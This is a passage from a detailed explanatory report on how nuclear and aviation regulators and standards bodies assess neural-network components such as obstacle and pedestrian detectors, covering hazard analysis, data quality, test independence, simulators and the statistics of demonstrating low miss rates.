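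| Employer, before use | Risk assessment, in writing with five or more employees; reasons why further precautions were not reasonably practicable | Risk assessment under national law |
| Employer, during use | Inspection records for the equipment that needs them; reports of serious accidents | Inspection records for the equipment that needs them; a list of accidents that kept workers off for more than three days |

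## What do nuclear and aviation regulators ask for?

Workplace and machinery law leaves companies to work out how much evidence about a neural network is enough. Nuclear and aviation regulators have gone into much more detail, though neither group has finished. British nuclear regulation requires a site's licence holder to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, but lets it choose how. Aviation authorities certify equipment before it enters service and list the objectives an applicant must meet.

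### What the nuclear regulators have published

The most detailed British text is a study that Adelard completed for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in March 2026. ONR commissioned the study, but it is not ONR policy. Adelard recommnd an approach and list questions that need more work, so a licensee could follow the whole approach and still fail to convince ONR.

ONR's own policy is much more general. ONR (2024) explained how its approach fits the five principles that the UK government set for all regulators: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. A licensee can't work out from these principles how many test images it needs. ONR has since published *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which presents the regulator's own views and the findings from a sandbox in which regulators and companies worked through two systems that interpret images.

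In September 2024 ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. It includes a four-box chart that sorts uses by how autonomous the AI is and how much a failure would matter for safety. In a later funding proposal, ONR used the chart to argue for moving gradually from uses that rank low on both scales to beneficial uses that rank higher.

The three regulators also worried that some operators might second-guess everything the AI does, while others might trust it completely and stop checking, which would make them an ineffective backup. The paper suggested conventional software as a guardrail, better training, and alarms that warn when the AI's performance is questionable.

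There is less international guidance. The IAEA's summary of the field dates from 2022. A more recent project by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that explaining an AI's output is not enough by itself for uses with higher safety consequences, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

### Analysing the system before the network

Adelard think that an AI component currently can't be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. They therefore recommend that the licensee justify the whole system around it, including the sensors, actuators, operators, connected computers and the process that produced the training data. They call this system "AI-modulated" because the more common term, "AI-enabled", implies a benefit that nobody has demonstrated yet.

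Hazard analysis usually starts from the ways each component can fail, but nobody can list these for a network with a million weights. Engineers can start instead from what the whole system might do wrong. Suppose a driverless vehicle carries drums of waste around a nuclear store, using a camera and a network to detect obstacles in its path. It might fail to stop, stop too late, or stop for no reason where it blocks an exit. Engineers can then ask which of these failures would hurt somebody and what else would prevent the harm.

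The licensee should also state how much autonomy the AI has. Adelard propose four levels, shown here with versions of the obstacle detector.

| Level | What the AI may do | Obstacle detector | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Provide information without suggesting an action | Displays distances to nearby objects | The operator may not notice that something is missing |
| Advice | Suggest or highlight something, which a person must review | Highlights an obstacle and recommends stopping | The operator may trust it too much or ignore it |
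| Limited control | Take simple actions of limited scope, with some oversight | Applies the brake | Engineers can list the kinds of error but not when they will happen |
| Full autonomy | Plan complex actions across several systems | Plans a new route and reschedules other vehicles | Nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions |

Adelard recommend that researchers develop methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. For now, Adelard expect full autonomy to be acceptable only where it has no safety significance or where something outside the AI, such as the walls around a robot, limits what the AI can do.

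The levels do not measure risk, because bad advice about a reactor could matter far more than a bad decision by an autonomous floor sweeper. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) therefore combines autonomy with the consequence of failure, and starts deployment with systems that pose minimal safety risk.

### Three ways to justify a network that will sometimes fail

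Adelard assume that the network will make mistakes. For each hazard, the licensee can then make one of three claims.

The licensee can claim that the system tolerates the failure. For example, if the drum vehicle is too slow and light to hurt anyone or damage a drum, a missed obstacle does no harm. To make this claim, the licensee has to know every possible output and show that all of them are safe, which is usually feasible only when the outputs are simple or something physically limits their effect. The licensee also has to show that the AI is a better choice than conventional equipment because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be safe within the same limits.

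The licensee can also claim that something else prevents the accident, such as a laser scanner, an automatic monitor or a person with a stop button. The licensee then needs evidence for that safeguard too.

The remaining claim is that the AI removes more risk than it adds. For example, suppose that people who inspect a contaminated building face a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fatal accident. A robot that uses a neural network to detect obstacles could replace them, but it would add a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of killing somebody outside. The total risk would fall by 80%. This is a good argument for sending in a robot, but it doesn't by itself justify using the network, because a robot that a person drives by remote control might reduce the risk further.

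### The data and the operator

The licensee needs some evidence that the network works, whichever claim it makes. Adelard want the safety case to justify the data under three principles, which they adapted from how engineers justify records of past operation.

- **Relevance:** the data suits the intended use. Photographs of city streets may teach a network little about drums under sodium lamps.
- **Integrity:** the data is trustworthy, with correct labels and nobody able to tamper with it.
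- **Sufficiency and completeness:** there is enough data for training and testing, and it covers the conditions in which the network has to work, including faults such as a failing camera.

Adelard concedes that no dataset will be perfect. The principles help an assessor judge how much each flaw matters, but they don't include a pass mark.

The operator's role also has to be designed. An operator can only catch the network's mistakes with enough time, experience and knowledge. Adelard note that a company may want AI so that it can employ less skilled people or process more work. Either change could remove the supervision that the safety case relies on. An operator who has watched the detector find 500 large crates may trust it to find a thin cable, which is much harder to see. If the detector makes an obvious mistake in its first week, the operator may ignore it from then on.

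Explanations of the system's decisions would help, but only if they were correct and the operator understood them. Adelard don't think current methods achieve this.

### How learning assurance works

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed scheme, set out in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It is not binding, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual certification projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how the scheme looks to companies that have to satisfy it.

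The central idea is learning assurance, which is all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and perform well on new inputs and on slightly altered ones. Learning assurance replaces part of the usual traceability from requirements to code with traceability through the data.

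Take a network that detects obstacles in front of a taxiing aircraft.

The applicant first defines the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. These might be paved taxiways, in daylight, without snow, with obstacles at least 50 centimetres tall. The trained component gets its own, more detailed description. Later steps can refer to these listed conditions. Teams can differ a lot in how much detail they include. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), an article on a collision avoidance system, reports a more detailed description than others had produced for the same use. Detail matters because a condition nobody wrote down, such as low sun on wet concrete, may also be missing from the data.

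The applicant derives requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling from the operating domain, then checks the data against them. Developers keep the training, validation and test sets under control and record where the data came from and how they prepared it. If the network later fails to detect a yellow tow bar, an investigator can check whether the training set contained any.

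Training happens on the ground, before the network enters service. The applicant documents the process well enough to trace the installed network to a particular dataset and training run. An applicant who wants to argue that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network also has to qualify the training tools. EASA would prefer applicants to rely on that argument as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed network that training produces.

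**Verification of the trained model.** The applicant sets performance measures in advance and tests the network on independent data. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network could be on new inputs. One simple limit of this kind, for a fixed network and *n* independent test images, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the statement is wrong. If the network misses 1% of obstacles in 10,000 images, its true miss rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians have tighter formulas for rare errors, but these calculations assume that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. EASA has supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of demonstrating such limits.

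**Verification of the implementation.** Converting the trained network to run on a much smaller computer on the aircraft may round its weights. If the system reports an obstacle at scores above 0.50, rounding could lower a score from 0.51 to 0.49, and the system would miss the obstacle. The applicant therefore documents each conversion and shows that it hasn't degraded the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that if the computer changes, the applicant needs to reassess which evidence still holds.

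EASA also expects explanations for engineers and for users, and recorded data to help accident investigators. Available methods cannot yet meet all of these expectations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls it an open problem to show, by technical means, how a network represents its surroundings.

### What the aviation rules leave out

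Aviation regulators grade equipment by how bad a failure would be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). For now, EASA accepts trained components only at levels C, D and E, and only if developers trained them by supervised learning before deployment. It doesn't allow a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

EASA is now turning the concept papers into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal's detailed specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation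 law. EASA doesn't appear to have adopted the specifications yet.

Alongside the rules, industry is writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to give applicants an agreed way to satisfy both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

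| Document | Position in late 2026 | Learning covered | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published, not binding | Mainly supervised, before deployment | Reinforcement learning, advanced automation |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Draft; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; consultation closed | Supervised and unsupervised | Reinforcement learning, generative AI, systems that reason from stored knowledge |
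| ARP6983 / ED-324, issue 1 | Draft | Supervised, before deployment, up to level C | Levels A and B, learning in service, reinforcement learning, security, human factors |

The controller at Yokkaichi used reinforcement learning, which the first issue of the joint standard does not cover. That may change, because EASA (2026) included the technique in the draft third issue of its concept paper.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. For example, Collins Aerospace got the FAA's agreement on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The company chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network still had to meet all the normal requirements.

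The FAA also thinks the draft joint standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the network they install. The agency wants requirements and evidence for the finished network's accuracy, expected error and statistical confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, and how well the data covers the valid inputs. This criticism seems fair, since even a well-documented process can produce a network that fails to detect tow bars.

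### The same obstacle detector under both systems

Suppose a supplier sells the same obstacle detector for the drum vehicle and the taxiing aircraft. In both, the network can apply the brakes while a person supervises. Adelard would call this limited control. EASA would probably call it Level 2, its category for AI that makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight.

| Question | Drum vehicle, on Adelard's proposals | Aircraft, under EASA's scheme |
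|---|---|---|
| Where does it work? | State the range of inputs and how often each kind occurs | Define the operating domain and link the data to it |
| Is the data good enough? | Argue from the three principles | Write data requirements and verify the data against them |
| How well does it perform? | Well enough to support the claims about the whole system | Meet set measures on independent data, with a limit on the error for new inputs |
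| What if it misses an obstacle? | Tolerate it, prevent the accident, or show that the AI reduces overall risk | Meet the full demands of the assigned level and add safeguards where knowledge of the network is incomplete |
| What if the network changes? | Retest extensively and revisit the hazard analysis | Identify which objectives the change affects and reassess them |
| Who decides how to show this? | The licensee, subject to challenge by ONR | EASA sets the objectives; the applicant proposes how to meet them |

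The supplier could prepare much of the evidence once for both customers. Both need a description of the operating conditions, a record of the data's history and quality, independent test results, and a way to identify the installed version. Each customer would still have to show that the data matches its own site or aircraft.

Nuclear and aviation regulators would treat a backup differently. If the drum vehicle keeps its laser scanner, the licensee can base its safety case mainly on the scanner and rely much less on the network. The aircraft maker can also add safeguards, but it can't justify doing less work on the network by pointing to the larger system around it.

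If missing an obstacle is serious enough to put the aircraft's network at level B, EASA won't currently accept the network, however good its test results are. Adelard propose no equivalent limit, so the licensee may still try to show that the network reduces the overall risk, though the argument would have to be very strong.

The nuclear approach makes better use of good engineering around a weak component, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the licensee and the regulator. EASA's list is more predictable and makes it harder for a company to forget steps such as the conversion to a smaller computer, but it leaves less room for a sensible design that doesn't fit the list. Neither approach gives a general figure for how many missed obstacles are acceptable, so that figure still has to come from the hazard analysis of the particular vehicle or aircraft.

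### Is this too expensive for ordinary industry?

A small manufacturer that runs six driverless vehicles in its factory doesn't have an aircraft maker's budget, and could reasonably conclude that these demands weren't meant for it. Adelard observe that people have to label most test cases or review the results, and that every change to a network requires more retesting than a change to conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that even in aviation, the extra cost of satisfying European and US regulators separately would probably rule out machine learning.

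The demands usually grow with the consequences of failure. In their draft, SAE International and EUROCAE scale the objectives and records to the effect a failure would have on safety. For lower-hazard applications, Adelard accepts that a company may reasonably start from a network trained by someone else if building its own would take disproportionate data and effort. EASA's examples also include finding damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images, which many factories also do. If an inspector still examines every image, the company needs far less evidence than it would for a network that controls a brake.

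Suppliers can also spread the cost across customers. If the evidence for an obstacle detector costs £2 million, a factory that develops its own for six vehicles pays about £333,000 per vehicle. A supplier that sells 5,000 detectors has to recover £400 on each. A factory that buys one would still need to test it in its own lighting and with its own loads, but wouldn't have to repeat the whole programme.

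I find the reply about scaling convincing for inspection aids and altitude advice, and much weaker for a network that protects people near machines.

In aviation, a failure that could kill a small number of passengers normally counts as "hazardous", which puts the equipment at level B. If a factory applied the same scale to its workers, a network that is the only thing stopping a robot from crushing somebody would be above the joint standard's limit, so the scale would not make the network easier to justify. The factory would probably do better to keep using a conventional scanner to stop the robot and use the network for something less critical.

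## What must the data and the tests show?

Under any of these schemes, a manufacturer that relies on a network to detect people must produce test results. How much the results prove depends on which situations the test data cover and how many of them are separate. Finding the person in all of 10,000 images may prove very little if the images came from one camera on one afternoon.

### From the hazard analysis to the data

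For example, a lorry reversing in a waste yard might brake when a neural network detects a person in images from its rear camera. The hazard analysis might list people who walk behind the lorry, crouch to clear spilt rubbish, fall over, or stand half hidden by a skip.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 starts the data work from the hazard analysis. Developers define the operating domain as precisely as they can, then identify which parts of the dataset correspond to each risk. Clause 9.3.3 lists four criteria for the result.

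| Criterion | What to check for the lorry | How the data might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazardous scenario is represented | There are images of people walking, crouching, lying and half hidden | Nobody photographed a person lying down |
| The data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario | Crouching people appear at various distances, in various clothing, light and weather | All the crouching people wear orange jackets |
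| The data for each situation are large and diverse enough | There are enough separate encounters to support the required miss rate | Two volunteers supplied all 4,000 crouching images |
| Results stay stable under expected variation | The network still detects the person if he shifts slightly or the lens is a little dirty | The network detects him in one frame and loses him in the next |

Developers can find missing scenarios most easily if they tag every image with attributes such as posture and distance. They can then search for "lying down, within three metres" and see whether any images match. But if the hazard analysis omits a mechanic working under the tailgate, nobody will search for one, and a dataset without mechanics will pass. Trials in a real yard are useful partly because they can reveal hazards that the analysis missed.

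Four postures, five kinds of clothing, four kinds of lighting, three of weather, three degrees of concealment and four distances make 2,880 combinations. Developers can borrow combinatorial testing from ordinary software to make sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which might take a few dozen scenes. Those scenes would include a crouching person in dark clothing and a crouching person in low sun, but might not include a crouching person in dark clothing in low sun.

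Developers also have to look for accidental patterns in the data. If everyone who crouches in the training and test images wears an orange jacket, the network may have learned to detect orange jackets, and the test can't reveal this. Developers can collect more images, generate synthetic ones, or remove real ones to restore the balance.

Unstable results often mean that the network has memorised details of its training images. Robustness testing looks for this kind of weakness systematically.

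A network can still fail when its dataset meets all four criteria, because training may not produce the behaviour that the data illustrate. The criteria mainly make it more likely that testing will expose the failure.

### Which people did the network miss?

An overall score can mislead. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) gives average miss rates for two networks, CSP and FPN. On the usual measure, CSP was slightly better, at 11.0% against 11.6%. For pedestrians in the foreground, who are in most danger, FPN was better, at 4.5% against 5.2%. The differences are small and the uncertainty ranges for the foreground figures overlap, but a developer who looked only at the usual measure would have picked the network that seems worse at detecting people close to the vehicle.

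Developers can find failures faster by choosing difficult test images. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes running one pedestrian detector on randomly chosen road images and on images selected for risk. A score for how well the images exposed critical failures was 34.0% for the random images and 98.5% for the selected ones. The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the selected images.

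That 87.3% doesn't estimate how often the detector misses people on the road, because the selection favoured hard images. To estimate a rate in use, a tester has to weight each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose the lorry's network misses 10 of 500 crouching people (2%) and none of 500 upright people. The raw miss rate is 1%. If only 1 in 100 people behind the lorry crouch, the estimated rate in use is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) cites a method called CUBICS that weights results this way. The weighted figure is right for overall risk, but a safety case should also report the 2% for crouching people, since they may be the same two workers every day.

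### Labels

A test compares the network's answers with labels, so it can be no more accurate than the labels. Suppose the limit is one miss per 1,000 people, and annotators overlook one person in 200. If an annotator overlooks a man in deep shadow and the network misses him too, the test counts the network's answer as correct. Up to five misses per 1,000 people could go unrecorded, which is five times the limit. People and networks probably struggle with many of the same images, so labelling errors are likely to hide failures where the network is weakest.

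Labelling errors can also make a network look worse than it is. Patel and Jung tested networks that detect cars in laser-scanner data. One setting accepted 1,536 apparent false detections that barely touched a labelled car, if at all, and overlapped no other labelled object. Some of these may have been real cars that nobody had labelled, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

Staged tests avoid much of this problem. If a test manager tells a volunteer where to stand and records the position, the label doesn't depend on anyone spotting the volunteer in the picture.

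Records from real use are harder to label. If the lorry brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that somebody then has to reconstruct what would have happened if the lorry had not braked, usually with a simulation that may itself be wrong.

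### Keeping test data separate from training data

In one of the driving datasets that Patel and Jung used, consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. If a developer randomly splits these frames between training and testing, the network will have been trained on a near copy of almost every test image. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists this as a lack of independence.

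Developers can keep training and test data separate by putting each recording entirely in one set. Testing the lorry in yards that contributed no training images would be better still, because recordings of the same yard show the same walls, skips and staff. Under TR 5469, companies can enforce the separation with management procedures or software tools, or by giving the tests to a different team or organisation.

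Comparing the network with another one is a weaker check. If both learned from the same images, and none of those images shows anyone lying down, the two networks may agree on a wrong answer when someone is.

### When to trust a simulator

Testing a lorry's reversing camera with a real person lying behind the moving vehicle would be too dangerous. A simulator can generate thousands of such scenes and label each one correctly, because the program placed the person. Engineers can also simulate combinations of faults that would be impractical to produce on a real lorry.

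TR 5469 lists four attributes for judging whether a simulator deserves confidence. The simulator should be fit for purpose, which depends on the test. If the yard closes at dusk, the developers don't need a validated model of night images. It should also be able to reveal the relevant faults. A simulator in which lenses never get dirty can't show whether dirt matters. Its code and calculations should be correct, including for inputs that nobody has compared with reality. Finally, its output should be accurate, meaning that it reproduces real measurements closely enough.

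To check the simulator's accuracy, developers could stage 200 scenes in a real yard, recreate them in the simulator and run the network on both. They need to compare the results scene by scene, because matching totals can hide differences. If the network misses ten people in each set but not the same ten, the simulator isn't reproducing whatever makes the network fail.

Physical tests include effects that simulators often leave out, such as a delay between the computer and the brake. But these tests are too slow and expensive to replace simulation, so developers need both.

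Fast computers now make enormous simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and its source of correct answers can be trusted. If an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulated people are much easier to detect than real ones, only real images can reduce that doubt, which will be just as large after a million simulated tests without a miss.

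### How many tests without a miss?

Suppose the network misses a person with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the miss probability is below p, the tester makes n large enough that a network exactly at the limit would pass by luck with probability no more than 1 − C:

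(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is about 3/p. If the tester allows one miss, the chance of at most one miss must be 5% or less, and n rises to about 4.74/p. The limits in the table are the upper ends of the low-demand bands for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

| Limit on p | No misses, 95% confidence | No misses, 99% confidence | One miss, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
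| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | about 474 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |

The tester has to decide before the test starts how many misses to allow. If he plans 299 encounters, sees one miss, and extends the test to 474, a network exactly at the 1% limit gets two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

A network also needs to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1% and the true miss rate is 0.5%, the network will get through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will pass 74% of the time.

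Most developers would want to retrain after a miss, and the count then starts again from zero. They can't reuse the old test encounters if they used them to fix the problem. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence even with fresh data. A developer who puts 14 versions through separate 299-encounter tests has about a 50% chance that at least one will pass, even if all of them are exactly at the limit.

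These tests measure only whether the camera misses people. A camera that always reports a person would pass all of them, so the manufacturer also needs tests with nobody behind the lorry.

For a function that works continuously, the same reasoning requires about 3/λ hours without a failure, where λ is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires about 3 million hours, or roughly 340 machine-years. A hundred machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years.

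Testers can save time by counting encounters instead of hours, because they can skip the hours in which nobody is near the machine. If somebody steps behind a machine once every 24 hours of running, a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour corresponds to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and the test needs about 125,000 encounters. Staging that many would still be a huge undertaking.

### From one image to a whole encounter

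A moving vehicle usually gets several chances to detect a person. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that loses track of a stopped car after missing it in nine consecutive images and collides with it after five more misses. A single miss does no harm in that system, so the miss rate per image is of little use for estimating risk without an analysis of how misses combine across images.

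Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, did this for a network that warns pilots about No Entry signs at an airport. The safety assessment allowed the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system analyses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability q, the probability of failure is

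P = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For q = 0.1, P is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten therefore appears to be good enough, with some margin.

But consecutive images of one sign are very similar. In the worst case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. If it still missed one image in ten on average, the system would miss one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many as in the independent case.

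Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but defends the assumption that they are as a way to set requirements. He says that developers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences. This seems reasonable as long as developers do test whole sequences, because a network can meet the requirement for single images and still fail the requirement for the system.

Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent samples would show, with high confidence, that the measured error rate is within 0.012 of the true one. By the formula above, a test of complete encounters with signs would need about 15,000 encounters without a failure for 95% confidence. The two calculations use different confidence levels, but testing complete encounters has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about how the images within an encounter are related.

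### Why 10,000 frames may be worth 198

The same problem affects the size of a test. Suppose a tester has 10,000 video frames from 100 clips of people behind the lorry. If the network detects the person in one frame of a clip, it will probably detect him in the next. A common approximation for the number of independent tests that the frames are worth is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between results within a clip. With m = 100 and r = 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198 independent tests. If the network misses nobody, 10,000 independent tests would support a miss rate below about 0.03%, while 198 support only about 1.5%.

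Even a correlation of r = 0.01 would halve the effective number, to about 5,000. The tester can't estimate r from a test without misses, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to assume r = 1 and count each clip once. That count may still be too high if the same volunteer walked behind the same lorry in 50 of the clips.

Patel and Jung's results depended heavily on whether they counted frames or whole recordings as independent. Their networks attach an uncertainty to each detected car, and the system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. They tested whether thresholds that kept the share of false detections low in one set of conditions would also do so in another. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted frames as independent, but only 5 did when they counted whole recordings.

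One of Patel and Jung's datasets had 6,019 frames for these tests, but the frames came from only 150 recordings. To show that false detections stay below 1%, they would have needed at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it.

### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the test encounters resemble those in use. Suppose the lorry's network misses 1 person in 10,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 50 in low sun. If 1% of the test encounters have low sun, the overall miss rate is about 0.03%. In a yard where 20% of encounters have low sun, the same network's miss rate is about 0.41%, nearly 14 times as high.

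Patel and Jung found signs of this in real data. They chose a threshold in clear weather that kept the average share of false detections per frame at about 9%, and in rain the share rose to 17%. By a standard measure, the uncertainty scores separated right from wrong detections at least as well in rain, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the increase. However, the rain data came from 24 recordings, which differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the rain may not have been the cause.

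Some thresholds met a 1% limit in new conditions, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A system can avoid false detections by rejecting most of the real cars. For a camera that protects people, such missed detections would be far more dangerous than false alarms.

One solution is to test each important condition separately and require the network to meet the limit in all of them. The overall rate will then also be below the limit, however often each condition occurs, as long as the test encounters within each condition are realistic. Each condition needs its own set of encounters, so eight conditions with a limit of 0.001 would take 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 encounters without a miss.

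### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much anyone can learn from watching a program work. If an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Its chance of running a further million hours without failure is about 1 in 1,000. Targets for critical aircraft systems are of the order of 10⁹ hours. For an even chance of surviving that long, the program would first have to run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

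The argument uses no information about what is inside the program, so it applies equally to a neural network.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and each later fix improves reliability less. In one set of test records, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Rare combinations of posture, clothing and light could plausibly cause similarly rare errors in a camera system.

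A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance that the next product won't meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with such evidence gives more confidence, but far less than the most demanding targets require.

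Littlewood later chaired a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the group called the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software "quite modest" and recommended that safety cases should not require more.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set the fixed limits that other writers had credited to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. They also complained that targets were getting stricter without better ways to show that systems met them. The target for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system had been 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, and the target for a proposed later design was 10⁻⁹.

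Littlewood and Strigini defend numerical targets for design faults against engineers who consider them pointless because nobody can verify the strictest ones. They argue that it is useful to learn, before a system enters service, that the grounds for confidence in it are weak. Their argument seems right for neural networks too. A company that can run 3,000 realistic encounters can test a claim of one miss in 1,000, and it should design the rest of the machine so that a lower miss rate isn't needed.

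### Adding prior evidence

An assessor usually knows something before the tests begin, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar networks performed. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and then updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, because the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the network misses at most one person in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests. Bishop and colleagues introduced the approach, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), and later researchers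 applied it to autonomous vehicles.

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence a that the miss rate is no higher than a target t, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a weaker limit b. After n encounters without a miss, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula is based on the case where a good network is hardest to tell from a bad one. In that case, the good network's miss rate is exactly t and the bad network's is only just above b.

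With t = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 830 encounters without a miss to reach 95%. That is far fewer than the 2,995 required without prior evidence, but "95% confidence" now describes the assessor's belief, not how often a bad network would pass. An assessor who starts at 80% needs 1,731 encounters, and one who starts at 50% needs 3,270, which is more than without prior evidence. One who starts at 95% needs no tests at all, so the method is reliable only if the assessor has good reasons for the prior.

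A single miss greatly increases the number of encounters required. Suppose the assessor who started at 90% also believes that the miss rate can't be below one in a million. One miss then raises the requirement from 830 encounters to about 7,660. Without prior evidence, one miss raises it only from 2,995 to about 4,740. The conservative method has to allow for the possibility that a good network would almost never miss anyone, in which case even one miss strongly suggests a bad network.

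Salako and Muhammad found that the conclusion also depends on whether the records distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. If the assessor must allow that a good network might never make one of these kinds of error, a single error of that kind reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each kind, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example recovery took about 10¹³ further decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the records listed only "failures". A company with less detailed records could therefore reach a more favourable conclusion.

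Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that an assessment is guaranteed to be conservative only for a particular claim, set of evidence and statistical model. If the assessor wrongly assumes that the tests are independent, the result can be too optimistic, and even small departures from independence can have a large effect.

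*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the method to tests that may be correlated. In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad assumed that the assessor has some doubt about independence, and calculated that during a long run without failures the guaranteed confidence rises at first and then falls, eventually towards zero. It falls because an extremely long run of successes may mean that the conditions have stayed easy. For example, if a lorry works all summer without a miss, its camera still has not been tested in low winter sun.

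Researchers are still some way from applying this to a real industrial network. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposed a reliability model for trained classifiers that combines robustness evidence with how often different inputs occur in use. The 2026 analysis covers a monitor that decides whether an autonomous vehicle should intervene, but its targets are illustrative and its sample records are synthetic. It also leaves out label errors, and its results hold only until the software or the operating conditions change.

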